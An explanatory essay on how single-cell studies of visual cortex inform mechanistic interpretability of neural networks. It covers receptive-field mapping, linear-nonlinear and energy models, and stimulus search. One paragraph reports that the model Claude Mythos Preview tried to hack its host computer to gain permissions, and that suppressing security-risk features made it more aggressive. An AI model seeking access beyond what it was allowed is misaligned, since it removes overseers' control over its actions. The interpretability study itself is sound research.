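# What the study of visual cortex neurons teaches about reverse-engineering neural networks

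## What are the two fields trying to explain, and what would count as an explanation?

Visual neuroscience is the study of how the brain turns the light that reaches the eyes into sight. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger branch of artificial intelligence research, in which researchers try to explain a trained neural network by its internal parts and their interactions. Both fields study systems made of a very large number of simple elements, wired together, that jointly do something no single element can. Evolution and experience shaped the connections in a brain, and an automatic training procedure set those in an artificial network, so nobody designed the wiring in either one.

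Neuroscientists have studied single cells in the visual cortex since the 1950s. Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of their methods and run into some of the same difficulties. Researchers in each field disagree among themselves about what counts as an explanation, and how encouraging the record of visual neuroscience looks depends a good deal on which standard one accepts.

### From the eye to the temporal lobe

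Cells in the retina convert light into electrical signals. After some processing inside the eye, retinal ganglion cells carry the result along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. Cells there connect to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. According to the dyslexia review *Words as Visual Objects*, cells up to this point are sensitive to basic image properties such as contrast, colour and the orientation of edges, and each cell responds only within a small patch of the visual field. Beyond V1 the path divides. A dorsal stream runs up towards the parietal lobe and supports looking, reaching and grasping. A ventral stream runs forward into the temporal lobe and supports recognition.

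The main stages of the ventral stream after V1 are V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual field, and the pattern of light within it, that changes the cell's firing. According to *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization*, receptive fields grow about 2.5 times from one stage to the next, or roughly fifteenfold over three stages. The preferred stimuli also become more complex. As *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* recounts, V1 cells respond to short oriented lines, while some cells at the front of IT respond to whole objects or faces, largely regardless of position or size.

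Recognizing an object despite changes in its position and size is the hard part. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, point out that the same car produces a different pattern on the retina whenever its distance, angle, lighting or background changes. The visual system has to treat all these patterns as equivalent without confusing any of them with those from another object. It also does this quickly. Monkeys can report what is in a picture after about 250 milliseconds and people after about 350. Subtracting the time needed to move a hand leaves less than 200 milliseconds for visual processing.

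No later stage of visual processing can add information that the retina did not supply. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the stages change the format of that information. No simple rule can separate the patterns that cars produce in the retina from all the others, but in IT a weighted sum of the cells' responses, followed by a threshold, is enough. The task is to explain how the intervening stages bring this about.

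### What the instruments record

Brain cells signal mostly by spikes, which are pulses of voltage that last about a thousandth of a second and travel down a cell's output fibre. At a synapse, where the fibre meets another cell, a spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. One cell's spikes all look much alike, so researchers study how many there are and when they come. They usually summarise the spikes as a firing rate. For example, a cell that produces 12 spikes in 200 milliseconds is firing at 60 spikes per second. The count varies somewhat when the animal sees the same picture again, so experimenters repeat each stimulus many times and average the results.

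An electrode is a fine wire or silicon probe that picks up the voltage changes around nearby cells and times each spike to within a millisecond. Early experimenters recorded one cell at a time. Modern probes carry hundreds of contacts, and software uses the shape and location of each spike to work out which cell it came from. The method is biased towards cells that fire often, because it can't detect a cell that stays silent.

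In calcium imaging, researchers give cells a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, which flows into a cell when it spikes, and film the cells through a microscope. They can watch thousands of cells at once and see where each one lies. But the glow takes a good fraction of a second to fade, so spikes that come close together blur into one another, and researchers have to infer the spike count from the brightness. Either method samples only a small fraction of the cells in a monkey's V1, which has more than a hundred million.

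### What an artificial network is made of

Interpretability researchers often call the elements of an artificial network "neurons", but "unit" keeps them apart from the cells of a brain. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In many networks that function simply replaces negative totals with zero:

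*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The inputs are the *x*s, the weights are the *w*s, *b* is the constant, and *a* is the unit's activation. For example, a unit might read two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 on the left pixel, −1 on the right, and a constant of zero. Its activation is 0 when the pixels are equally bright, 6 when the left pixel has brightness 8 and the right has 2, and 0 when those values are swapped. The unit therefore detects edges that are brighter on the left. Positive weights are analogous to excitatory connections between cells, and negative weights to inhibitory ones.

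Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. Image networks usually apply the same small grid of weights, say five by five, at every position, which is called convolution. Language models have additional parts, such as attention heads, which move information from one word to another, but most of their computation also consists of weighted sums and simple fixed functions.

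The weights start out random. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. People choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but the training process sets the millions or billions of weights. It doesn't produce an explanation of why those weights work.

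An activation resembles a firing rate more than a spike, and it has no noise, because the same input gives the same number each time (barring deliberate randomness). Researchers can also get the responses of every unit to as many stimuli as they like. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the people who started the field, listed this advantage first in his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

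### What interpretability researchers are after, and what they owe to neuroscience

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares reverse-engineering a neural network to working out what a computer program does from its compiled version alone. The network's weights correspond to the low-level instructions that the machine executes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) break the work into three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They also describe the reverse approach, in which researchers start with a concept they care about and look for the parts that correspond to it. Researchers hope, among other things, to notice signs of dangerous behaviour inside a model, predict what it will do in untested situations, and change it in precise ways.

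In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, unit by unit and weight by weight. They said neuroscience and cell biology had inspired this approach. They looked for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are groups of features together with the weights that connect them.

Their main example was a family of units they called curve detectors. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. To support this label, they collected the photographs that activated each unit, tested the units on artificial curves, and found that when they rotated an image, one unit's activation fell as its neighbour's rose. They noted that much of this approach was classic visual neuroscience, and they thanked the vision scientist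 Brian Wandell for pressing them about tuning curves (plots of a cell's response against one property of the stimulus) and the importance of families of units.

In 2026 Olah gave a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, and asked the audience for help. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, he argued in part that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot make sense of the models, they probably cannot make sense of brains either. The attendee accepted the argument but thought it did not address what the audience cared about. Many people at such a conference want to understand animals, and would find a worm more interesting than a superhuman machine. A finding that satisfies someone who wants to make a system safe may therefore leave a biologist's questions unanswered.

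### Three levels of description

The most widely used scheme for sorting such questions comes from David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, describes its three levels: the computational theory (what problem the system solves, and why that is the right problem), the algorithm (the steps that solve it) and the implementation (the physical parts that carry out those steps). An earlier version by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, listing the mechanism and the hardware separately.

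Poggio's example is edge detection. The problem is to find where one surface ends and another begins, or where a surface turns or changes in reflectance. Sudden changes in image brightness are the best available sign of these places, which is the reason to compute them.

For the algorithm, consider a row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0. The differences between *those* are 0, 6, −6, 0, and the place where the sign flips from plus to minus is the edge. In a real image, with its specks and gradual shadings, one first blurs the picture and then looks for the sign flips, or zero-crossings, in

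∇²*G* ∗ *I*

where *I* is the image, *G* is a bell-shaped blur that the asterisk applies to it, and ∇² adds up the second derivatives in the two directions. A wide blur finds coarse edges and a narrow one finds fine edges, so the full procedure uses several.

The combined filter has a centre of one sign and a surround of the other, which closely matches the usual description of a retinal ganglion cell's receptive field. At the level of implementation, Poggio suggested that ganglion cells and the LGN do the filtering, and he conjectured that some V1 cells mark the zero-crossings. He said that experiments to test this conjecture were badly needed, and that nobody had yet completed an analysis at all three levels for any component of vision.

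The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found units in the artificial network InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth shading on the other. These units appear to help the network find the boundaries of objects, especially in photographs with an out-of-focus background. This problem is close to the one Marr posed for edges, but the network uses a quite different algorithm.

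An interpretability researcher knows a network's implementation completely and knows what the network as a whole was trained to do, but doesn't know the algorithm it uses (Marr's middle level) or what each part is for, whereas a neuroscientist has gaps at all three levels.

### Four tests of understanding

DiCarlo and colleagues observe that people who say they want to understand object recognition have different goals. An engineer might be content with a machine that recognises objects as well as a person does, however it works. Experimental neuroscientists tend to want a map of the relevant areas, or cellular targets that would let them change what an animal perceives or repair a damaged circuit. Interpretability researchers also differ in what they want. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to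 reach some other practical goal. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, want the network's computations translated into algorithms that people can follow.

These demands amount to four tests:

- Prediction. Given a stimulus nobody has tried before, can the researcher say how the cell, the unit or the whole system will respond?
- Control. Can the researcher pick a stimulus, or an intervention inside the system, that produces a chosen response?
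- Repair or replacement. Can the researcher mend a broken part, or substitute a home-made one that does the same job?
- Algorithm. Can the researcher write down the steps by which the system gets from input to output?

The curve detectors do well on all four. They responded to the artificial curves as expected, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When Olah and colleagues had a computer generate images from scratch to activate a detector, the images were full of curves. The steps can also be read from the weights. A detector receives positive weights from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers, at positions along the arc where their orientation fits, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Finally, the researchers used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. The researchers did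 not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates the units. Curves are also an easy case, because their detectors are close to the input and curves are simple to draw.

More often a model or a theory passes one test and fails another. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clocks: on a twelve-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2. Anyone who knows the task can predict every correct answer without opening the network. Asked how the network does it, they would probably guess that it adds the numbers and takes away 12 when the total is too big, and they would be wrong. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as rotations. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150; together they make 420, which is a full circle plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network works with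 the sines and cosines of such angles, through identities like

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Someone who assumed the wrong algorithm would search the weights for a subtraction step that isn't there, and would have little idea which weights to alter to change an answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that many algorithms can produce the same outputs, but they think behaviour can still be useful evidence. The mistakes a system makes in unusual cases can reveal which algorithm it uses.

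Researchers can also control a system's behavior without knowing the algorithm behind it. DiCarlo and colleagues cite an experiment in which artificially activating cells in a monkey's IT shifted, in a predictable direction, what the animal reported seeing. In the same review, they describe the algorithm behind recognition as little understood.

Researchers can correctly identify what parts of a network represent and still be wrong about how changing them will affect its behaviour, as a recent case from a language model shows. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Anthropic studied episodes in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler components, the company's researchers found active features that represented security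 risks and unsafe code. When they suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise a risky action as one to avoid.

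## How did neuroscientists find out what a visual cell responds to?

The researchers who studied Claude Mythos Preview could at least say what its features responded to, but in 1950 nobody could say that about most cells in the visual system. Physiologists began to find out by shining small lights into animals' eyes, listening to single cells through a loudspeaker, and drawing maps of the responses by hand. Later researchers turned these maps into equations and worked out how to fit the equations to a cell's responses automatically.

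### Mapping the retina with spots

The physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline had already used a small spot of light to map the receptive fields of single cells in frogs. Some cells fired when the light came on, some when it went off, and some at both times. Each cell responded in much the same way wherever in its receptive field the light fell.

Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, recorded from retinal ganglion cells in cats. He rested a fine electrode on a cell and projected spots of light, some only a tenth of a millimetre across, onto the retina around it. In a typical cell, a spot near the electrode tip caused firing while the light was on. A spot half a millimetre away caused firing only after the light went off, and a spot in between caused both responses. By testing point by point, Kuffler mapped an "on" region in the centre and an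 "off" region around it. Other cells had the reverse arrangement.

Kuffler then flashed two spots at once, one in the centre and one in the surround. Each spot weakened the other's effect, and a much brighter spot could cancel the other's response completely. To check whether stray light inside the eye caused this, he also shone both beams on the same place. There the effects added up, which meant that the centre and the surround did oppose each other.

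*Early Vision* (Pillow, 2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with arithmetic. For each unit of brightness, light on the centre adds 5 spikes and light on the whole surround subtracts 4. Uniform light of brightness 1 therefore produces 5 − 4 = 1 spike, and uniform light of brightness 2 produces 10 − 8 = 2. A spot of brightness 1 that covers only the centre produces 5. At a border between regions of brightness 2 and 1, a cell just on the bright side, with a quarter of its surround across the border, produces 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 spikes, more than cells deeper in the bright region. A cell just on the dark side, also with a quarter of its surround across the border, produces 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, fewer than cells deeper in the dark region, so the cells' output exaggerates the border.

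The maps depended on the background light. When Kuffler turned it up, the fields shrank and the response from the surround tended to disappear. Some cells then seemed to have a pure "on" or "off" field, until he dimmed the background or used a larger spot. Whenever he searched carefully, he found both components.

### Bars and edges in the cortex

In 1958 David Hubel joined Torsten Wiesel in Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, where they tried to do the same thing in the visual cortex. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that they got almost nowhere for about a month because the cells would not respond to spots. Then they kept recording from one cell for nine hours. After several hours without results, the cell suddenly fired very fast as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was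 responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot. It responded to this line only within a narrow range of orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel worried for months that the cells' preference for particular orientations was an optical artefact, like the streaks people see around street lamps when they squint. Hubel thought the best evidence against this was that cells recorded one after another along a single electrode track preferred different orientations. A flaw in the eye's optics should have affected them all alike.

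Hubel and Wiesel's first full account, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), was based on 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours. They shone a spot of light at one position after another and marked on paper whether it raised or lowered the cell's firing. The resulting maps showed long, narrow excitatory and inhibitory regions lying side by side. One cell responded weakly to a spot in the middle of its field, strongly to a vertical slit of light through that spot, and not at all to a horizontal one. The slits had different effects because the vertical slit filled the excitatory strip, while the horizontal one covered only a little of that strip and more of the inhibitory regions on either side.

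(The words "excitatory" and "inhibitory" have since fallen out of favour for these regions. A dark bar on an "inhibitory" region can excite the cell strongly, so researchers now usually call the regions ON and OFF.)

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) divided 303 cells into two classes and called 233 of them simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions. A map of these regions made with spots of light is enough to predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes.

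The other 70 cells were complex. Small spots had no effect on them or gave mixed responses all over the field. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge, bright on the left and dark on the right, anywhere in a region 16 degrees across. (A degree of visual angle is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Another fired vigorously to a black horizontal bar anywhere in its field, and stopped when they tipped the bar by more than about 10 degrees. These cells' firing depended strongly on orientation and little on exact position.

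Without a map to guide them, Hubel and Wiesel tried one shape after another. They acknowledged that this could make them over- or underestimate how complex a cell's best stimulus was. Later searches for the best stimulus had the same problem. The division into classes was also less certain than it looks from the numbers. They had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and said that closer study might have shown some of these to be complex.

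In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) also point out that if a simple cell is defined as one whose map predicts its responses, then any cell whose map fails counts as complex, and nobody can ever find a simple cell that the theory gets wrong. They cite evidence that simple and complex cells may be the ends of a continuum.

Hubel and Wiesel burned tiny lesions to mark the electrode's position, then sliced and stained the brain to reconstruct the electrode's path. In all four tracks that ran straight or nearly straight down through the cortex, the preferred orientation stayed the same from cell to cell, while it changed several times along every slanting track. They concluded that cells with the same preferred orientation lie together in columns, each probably about half a millimetre wide at the surface. As with the curve detectors in InceptionV1,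 the cells were easier to interpret as a family covering different orientations than one at a time.

### A proposal about the wiring

The LGN cells that send input to V1 have round receptive fields, like those in the retina, so they respond about equally to a bar at any angle. The preference for one orientation must therefore arise in the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell receives excitatory connections from a set of LGN cells whose "on" centres lie in a row.

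Suppose a simple cell receives input from five LGN cells whose receptive-field centres lie in a row. Each LGN cell sends one unit of excitation when a bar of light covers its centre, and the simple cell needs at least three units to fire. The simple cell fires when the bar lies along the row and covers all five centres, but not when the bar lies across the row and covers only one. Light over the whole area has little effect because light in each LGN cell's surround largely cancels the effect of light in its centre.

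In their scheme, a complex cell receives connections from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions. An edge with that orientation anywhere in their combined area activates at least one of the simple cells, which is enough to excite the complex cell. The simple cell acts somewhat like an "and", since it requires light at several points at once, and the complex cell acts somewhat like an "or". The columns fit this idea because they place the cells that would have to connect next to each other.

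The proposal was simple and explained a lot, but Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence for it. They had inferred the connections from the cells' responses, and they called the scheme tentative. They wrote that one would ideally examine each of the cells that feed a given cortical cell, but this was far beyond the techniques of the time. Testing the scheme properly required methods that could examine the connections directly.

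By 1981 Hubel still regarded the exact wiring as unknown, and some observations didn't fit easily. About half of complex cells respond much better to movement in one direction than in the other, which he thought probably also required delayed inhibition. Monkeys have an extra stage of cells with round fields between the LGN and the simple cells, and nobody knew why. He and Wiesel had also found cells that stop responding when a line gets too long, and named them "hypercomplex" because they believed these cells came next in the hierarchy. Another researcher then found the same property in otherwise simple cells, and Hubel came to think the name was awkward.

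### The linear-nonlinear model

The map of a simple cell amounts to a set of weights, positive in the ON regions and negative in the OFF regions. Researchers write the cell's firing rate as

rate = *f*(*k* · *x*)

Here *x* is the image, as a list of pixel brightnesses measured from mid-grey, so dark pixels are negative. The filter *k* is a list of weights, one per pixel. The dot means multiplying each brightness by its weight and adding up the results, and *f* is a fixed curve that turns the total into a firing rate. This is called the linear-nonlinear model. If *f* replaces negative totals with zero, the model has the same formula as a unit in an artificial network. To allow for the time a cell takes to respond, *x* can include the last few frames of a film, and *k* then has a weight for each pixel in each frame.

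The curve *f* affects how selective a cell is. According to Carandini and colleagues, a map of a simple cell's field predicts the cell's favourite orientation well, but it also predicts stronger responses to other orientations than the cell actually gives. A threshold in *f* can account for much of this difference. Suppose the weighted sum is 10 for a bar at the best angle, 6 for a bar tilted 20 degrees away from it, and 2 for a bar tilted 40 degrees away. If the cell fires only in proportion to the amount above 5, its responses are 5, 1 and 0, which are much more selective than the weighted sums.

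Mapping with spots is slow and depends on the experimenter's choice of spots. A more automatic method is to show the animal random noise, in which the brightness of each pixel at each moment is drawn independently from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The experimenter then averages the noise images that came just before spikes. For a linear-nonlinear cell, this spike-triggered average is proportional to *k*.

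Each noise image is the sum of a multiple of *k* and a remainder at right angles to *k*. The remainder contributes nothing to *k* · *x*, so it doesn't affect the firing rate. In Gaussian white noise, the remainder is also independent of the multiple of *k*, so a spike provides no information about it. The remainder is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so over many spikes it averages to zero, leaving only a multiple of *k* in the average.

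Integration by parts gives the size of that multiple. If E stands for an average over all the noise images, and *f*′ is the slope of *f*, then

E[*x* *f*(*k* · *x*)] = σ² E[*f*′(*k* · *x*)] *k*

Dividing by the average firing rate turns the left-hand side into the spike-triggered average:

spike-triggered average = σ² (E[*f*′] / E[*f*]) *k*

In the special case where *f* is a straight line of slope 1, this rearranges to

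*k* = average rate × spike-triggered average / σ²

which is the formula that *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft textbook chapter, gives for the best linear estimate of a cell's firing rate. But nothing in the argument requires a straight line. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, presented a version of the technique that copes with a common kind of nonlinearity and suits recordings from many cells at once. With *k* in hand, researchers can recover *f* too, by plotting the cell's actual firing rate against *k* · *x* and drawing a smooth curve through the points.

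This can work well. Carandini and colleagues show a ganglion cell from a guinea pig's retina for which 100 seconds of responses to flickering noise were enough to fit the model. The model then accounted for 81% of the variation in the cell's firing rate on new noise. But they warn that changing almost anything about the test would quickly make the predictions worse. Raising the contrast, for example, makes the filter weaker and faster, and contrast changes all the time in natural scenes.

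### When the average is blank

The formula also shows when the method fails. If *f* rises as much on one side of zero as on the other, its slopes cancel, so E[*f*′] and the spike-triggered average are both zero. Many complex cells behave like this. They respond equally to a light bar and a dark bar in the same place, so the two bars cancel in the average.

A hypothetical cell with only two input pixels illustrates the problem and one solution. Each pixel is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The cell's response is the square of the first pixel's value, so it fires one spike when that pixel is −1 or +1 and none when it is 0. The second pixel has no effect.

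The cell fires to six of the nine possible images. The first pixel is +1 in three of those six and −1 in the other three, so its average is zero. The second pixel's average is also zero, so the spike-triggered average shows no receptive field. But the first pixel varies more among the images that caused a spike than among all nine. Its variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 over all nine images and 1 over those six, where its value is always 1 away from the mean.

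| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all images | 0 | 0 |
| Average, images that caused a spike | 0 | 0 |
| Variance, all images | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Variance, images that caused a spike | 1 | 2/3 |

In a real experiment the relevant pattern may spread over hundreds of pixels, so it isn't enough to check the pixels one at a time. In a method called spike-triggered covariance, researchers calculate how every pair of pixels varies together among the images that preceded spikes, and arrange the results in a table called a covariance matrix. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along that pattern. In white noise, patterns that don't affect the cell keep roughly their original variance. An unusually high variance reveals a pattern that excites the cell in both its positive and negative forms, while an unusually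 low one points to a pattern that suppresses firing. For instance, if the two-pixel cell fired only when the first pixel was 0, that pixel's variance would fall from 2/3 to 0.

The covariance method can also miss a pixel that affects the cell. Suppose a pixel can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the cell fires 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 spikes respectively. The pixel's average is zero over all the images and also among the spikes. Its variance is 2 over all the images and also among the spikes, since half the spikes come with a squared value of 4 and half with a squared value of 0. Neither the average nor the covariance shows that the pixel matters, though the cell never fires at −1 or 1. Real cells probably seldom respond this way, but an experimenter who relied on these two methods alone wouldn't notice one that did.

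### The energy model of complex cells

Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed the standard mathematical account of complex cells in 1985, and called it the energy model. It uses two filters and adds up their squares:

rate = (*k*₁ · *x*)² + (*k*₂ · *x*)²

Each of the two filters is a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges, much like a simple cell's receptive field. The filters have the same orientation and stripe width, but their stripes are offset from each other by a quarter of a cycle.

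Show the cell a striped pattern with the right orientation and stripe width, and slide it along. If φ is the pattern's position within the cycle, the first filter gives *A* cos φ and the second gives *A* sin φ, where *A* depends on the contrast. The sum of the squares is

*A*² cos² φ + *A*² sin² φ = *A*²

which doesn't depend on φ at all. The response stays the same wherever the stripes fall, and it also stays the same if black and white change places. Tilting the pattern reduces both filter outputs, and the response drops.

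This is close to what Hubel and Wiesel proposed. A firing rate can't be negative, so one simple cell can't signal both the positive and the negative outputs of a filter. Two cells can, if one squares the positive outputs and the other squares the negative ones. Four simple cells, a quarter of a cycle apart, would then be enough to provide the input to one complex cell.

Spike-triggered covariance largely finds these two filters in real cells from cats. In the complex-cell section of the review by Carandini and colleagues, Yang Dan, whose group worked on cats, reports that the method found two significant patterns for most of the complex cells they tested. Both patterns looked like simple-cell receptive fields, with stripes of similar width, offset from each other by about a quarter of a cycle. The cells fired faster as either pattern got stronger, in its positive or negative form.

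This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as the review acknowledges. Covariance is calculated from squares and products, and the energy model is a sum of squares, so the method is very well suited to recovering an energy model. Researchers found somewhat more independent support by training small artificial networks to reproduce the responses of complex cells. These networks tended to learn connections that closely resembled the energy model, although their feedforward layout also restricted what they could learn.

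In monkeys, the same analysis found additional patterns for some complex cells, some that excited the cell and others that suppressed it. The additional excitatory patterns would make sense if a complex cell combined several similar subunits in different positions, as Hubel and Wiesel had imagined, rather than just two filters. The suppressive patterns mainly seemed to divide the response rather than subtract from it. Monkeys may differ from cats, but the review also mentions technical reasons for the different results, such as the amount of data. It takes a great many spikes to distinguish a pattern with a weak effect from chance, so complex cells in cats may also have more than two filters.

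### Dividing by the neighbours

Neither model so far explains why a cell's response levels off as contrast increases. Nor do they explain why a pattern that has no visible effect on a cell by itself, such as stripes at right angles to its preferred orientation, can weaken the response to the preferred pattern. David Heeger proposed in 1992 that each cell's response is divided by the combined activity of the cells around it. In a common form, this is

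*R*ᵢ = *g* *E*ᵢ / (*c* + Σⱼ *E*ⱼ)

where *E*ᵢ is the squared filter output of the cell in question (or, for a complex cell, the sum of two squares), and Σⱼ *E*ⱼ adds up the corresponding outputs of all the cells with receptive fields in the same area. The constant *g* sets the scale, and *c* keeps the response small when the image is faint. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalisation.

Suppose *g* is 100 and *c* is 10. A striped pattern gives the cell an output of 10 and the whole group a total of 20, so the firing rate is 1,000/30, or about 33 spikes per second. Doubling the contrast doubles each filter's output and so quadruples the squares, to 40 and 80. But the rate rises only to about 44, and it stays below 50 however high the contrast goes. Adding a second set of stripes across the original pattern lowers the rate. The cell's own output stays at 10, but other cells respond to the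 new stripes and raise the total to 40, so the firing rate falls to 20.

Heeger suggested that the equation describes cells inhibiting one another. By 2005, as Carandini and colleagues note with some irony, supporters of the model favoured a very different biological explanation but kept more or less the same equation. In Marr's terms, they had changed the implementation but not the algorithm.

It also matters which neighbours the model counts. *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* (Fang, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing many cells. People looked at patterns of straight parallel lines and patterns of curved lines, and the curved ones produced about twice the response, even in V1. The usual version of the model, which counts all neighbours equally whatever orientation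 they prefer, predicted roughly equal responses.

They got a much better fit when they changed the model so that, among cells at nearby locations, only those with the same preferred orientation took part in the division. Neighbours then suppress one another strongly in a pattern of parallel lines, where they all share an orientation, and less in a pattern of curves, where they often don't. But a second model, which divided by how unevenly the image's energy was spread across orientations, also accounted for the difference without a special rule about matching neighbours. The experiment showed that the old formula was wrong for these images, but it didn't settle which new one the brain uses.

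### What the form of the model decides in advance

The model behind each of these methods limits the form of its results. A spike-triggered average is always a single image, whether the cell has one filter, a dozen, or none that a single image could capture. Spike-triggered covariance can return several patterns, but they are always at right angles to one another because they are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. The filters of the cells that provide input to a complex cell need not be at right angles.

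Even a perfect fit can leave the parts undetermined. Take the two filters of an energy model and replace them with

(*k*₁ + *k*₂)/√2 and (*k*₁ − *k*₂)/√2

Squaring and adding these cancels the cross terms and leaves the total unchanged. The two pairs of filters therefore predict the same response to every image, so researchers can't determine which pair the brain has, if either, just by showing images and counting spikes. The fitted filters describe what the cell responds to, but it takes further evidence to show that they are its inputs.

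This difficulty also arises in artificial networks, such as one with two hidden units that receives the same two pixels as before. The first unit computes max(0, *x*₁), the second computes max(0, −*x*₁), and the output is their sum, which is the absolute value of the first pixel. The second pixel has no effect.

A common way to find out which pixels matter to a network is to calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For this network, the gradient for the first pixel is +1 when the pixel is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its average over a balanced set of images is zero, the same as for the pixel that has no effect on the output. The spike-triggered average fails for the same reason. For Gaussian noise, it equals the average gradient multiplied by a constant, as the formula for E[*x* *f*(*k* · *x*)] shows.

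Squaring the gradients before averaging them fixes this case, giving the first pixel a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. But a network that output the value of the first pixel would produce the same scores, although it responds oppositely to light and dark and this one responds to both alike. With only two hidden units, a researcher can tell the networks apart by reading their weights. That is much harder with millions of units, and researchers usually have to choose a method, with its assumptions, before they know what kind of answer they need.

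## Does the stimulus that excites a cell most tell you what the cell does?

Whichever model they want to fit, experimenters can show a cell only a tiny fraction of the possible images, so they must choose which ones to show. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, gives the example of a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, each with 64 possible shades of grey (6 bits). There are 64⁶⁴ such patches, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. At four images a second, an experimenter can show 14,400 in an hour.

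One way to choose stimuli is to use random noise, which works for simple cells in V1. But *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports that averaging noise images has not yielded useful results in higher visual areas, where the cells are too nonlinear. To study those cells, researchers have mostly looked for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most, and have often named the cell after it.

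### Simplifying an object

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues in Japan developed a way of doing this for cells in IT. They recorded from a cell in an anaesthetised monkey and showed the monkey one object after another until one made the cell fire strongly. Then they made a picture of that object and simplified it step by step, for example by removing the colour or replacing a part with a plain geometric shape. They kept each change if the cell still fired strongly and undid it if the response dropped. They called the simplest picture that still fully excited the cell its critical feature. For one cell that responded to a water bottle, the critical feature was an upright ellipse with something projecting from the bottom.

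The result depends on the starting object, since taking things away can't reveal a feature the object never had. It can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a cell fires at its full rate whenever a picture contains a red patch or a dark disc, and the starting object has both. An experimenter who removes the colour first will conclude that the cell detects only dark discs, while one who removes the disc first will conclude that it detects only red.

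Simplifying an effective picture also doesn't reveal changes that would excite the cell more. Ponce and colleagues note that when other researchers distorted an effective picture instead, cells often responded better to the distorted version.

### Searching by computer

Ponce and colleagues automated the search with a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. The network had learned from more than a million photographs, so its pictures share many of the statistics of natural images, though they rarely look realistic.

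Each experiment began with 40 pictures made from random grey textures. A monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode in IT recorded spikes from one cell or a few neighbouring ones, which the researchers counted. A program kept the lists of numbers behind the ten pictures that drew the strongest responses, and made 30 new lists by mixing and slightly altering the lists from that round, favouring the more successful ones. The process ran for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

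Responses to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the evolved picture was stronger in 24 of them. The pictures evolved for one cell repeatedly showed a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this cell responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys.

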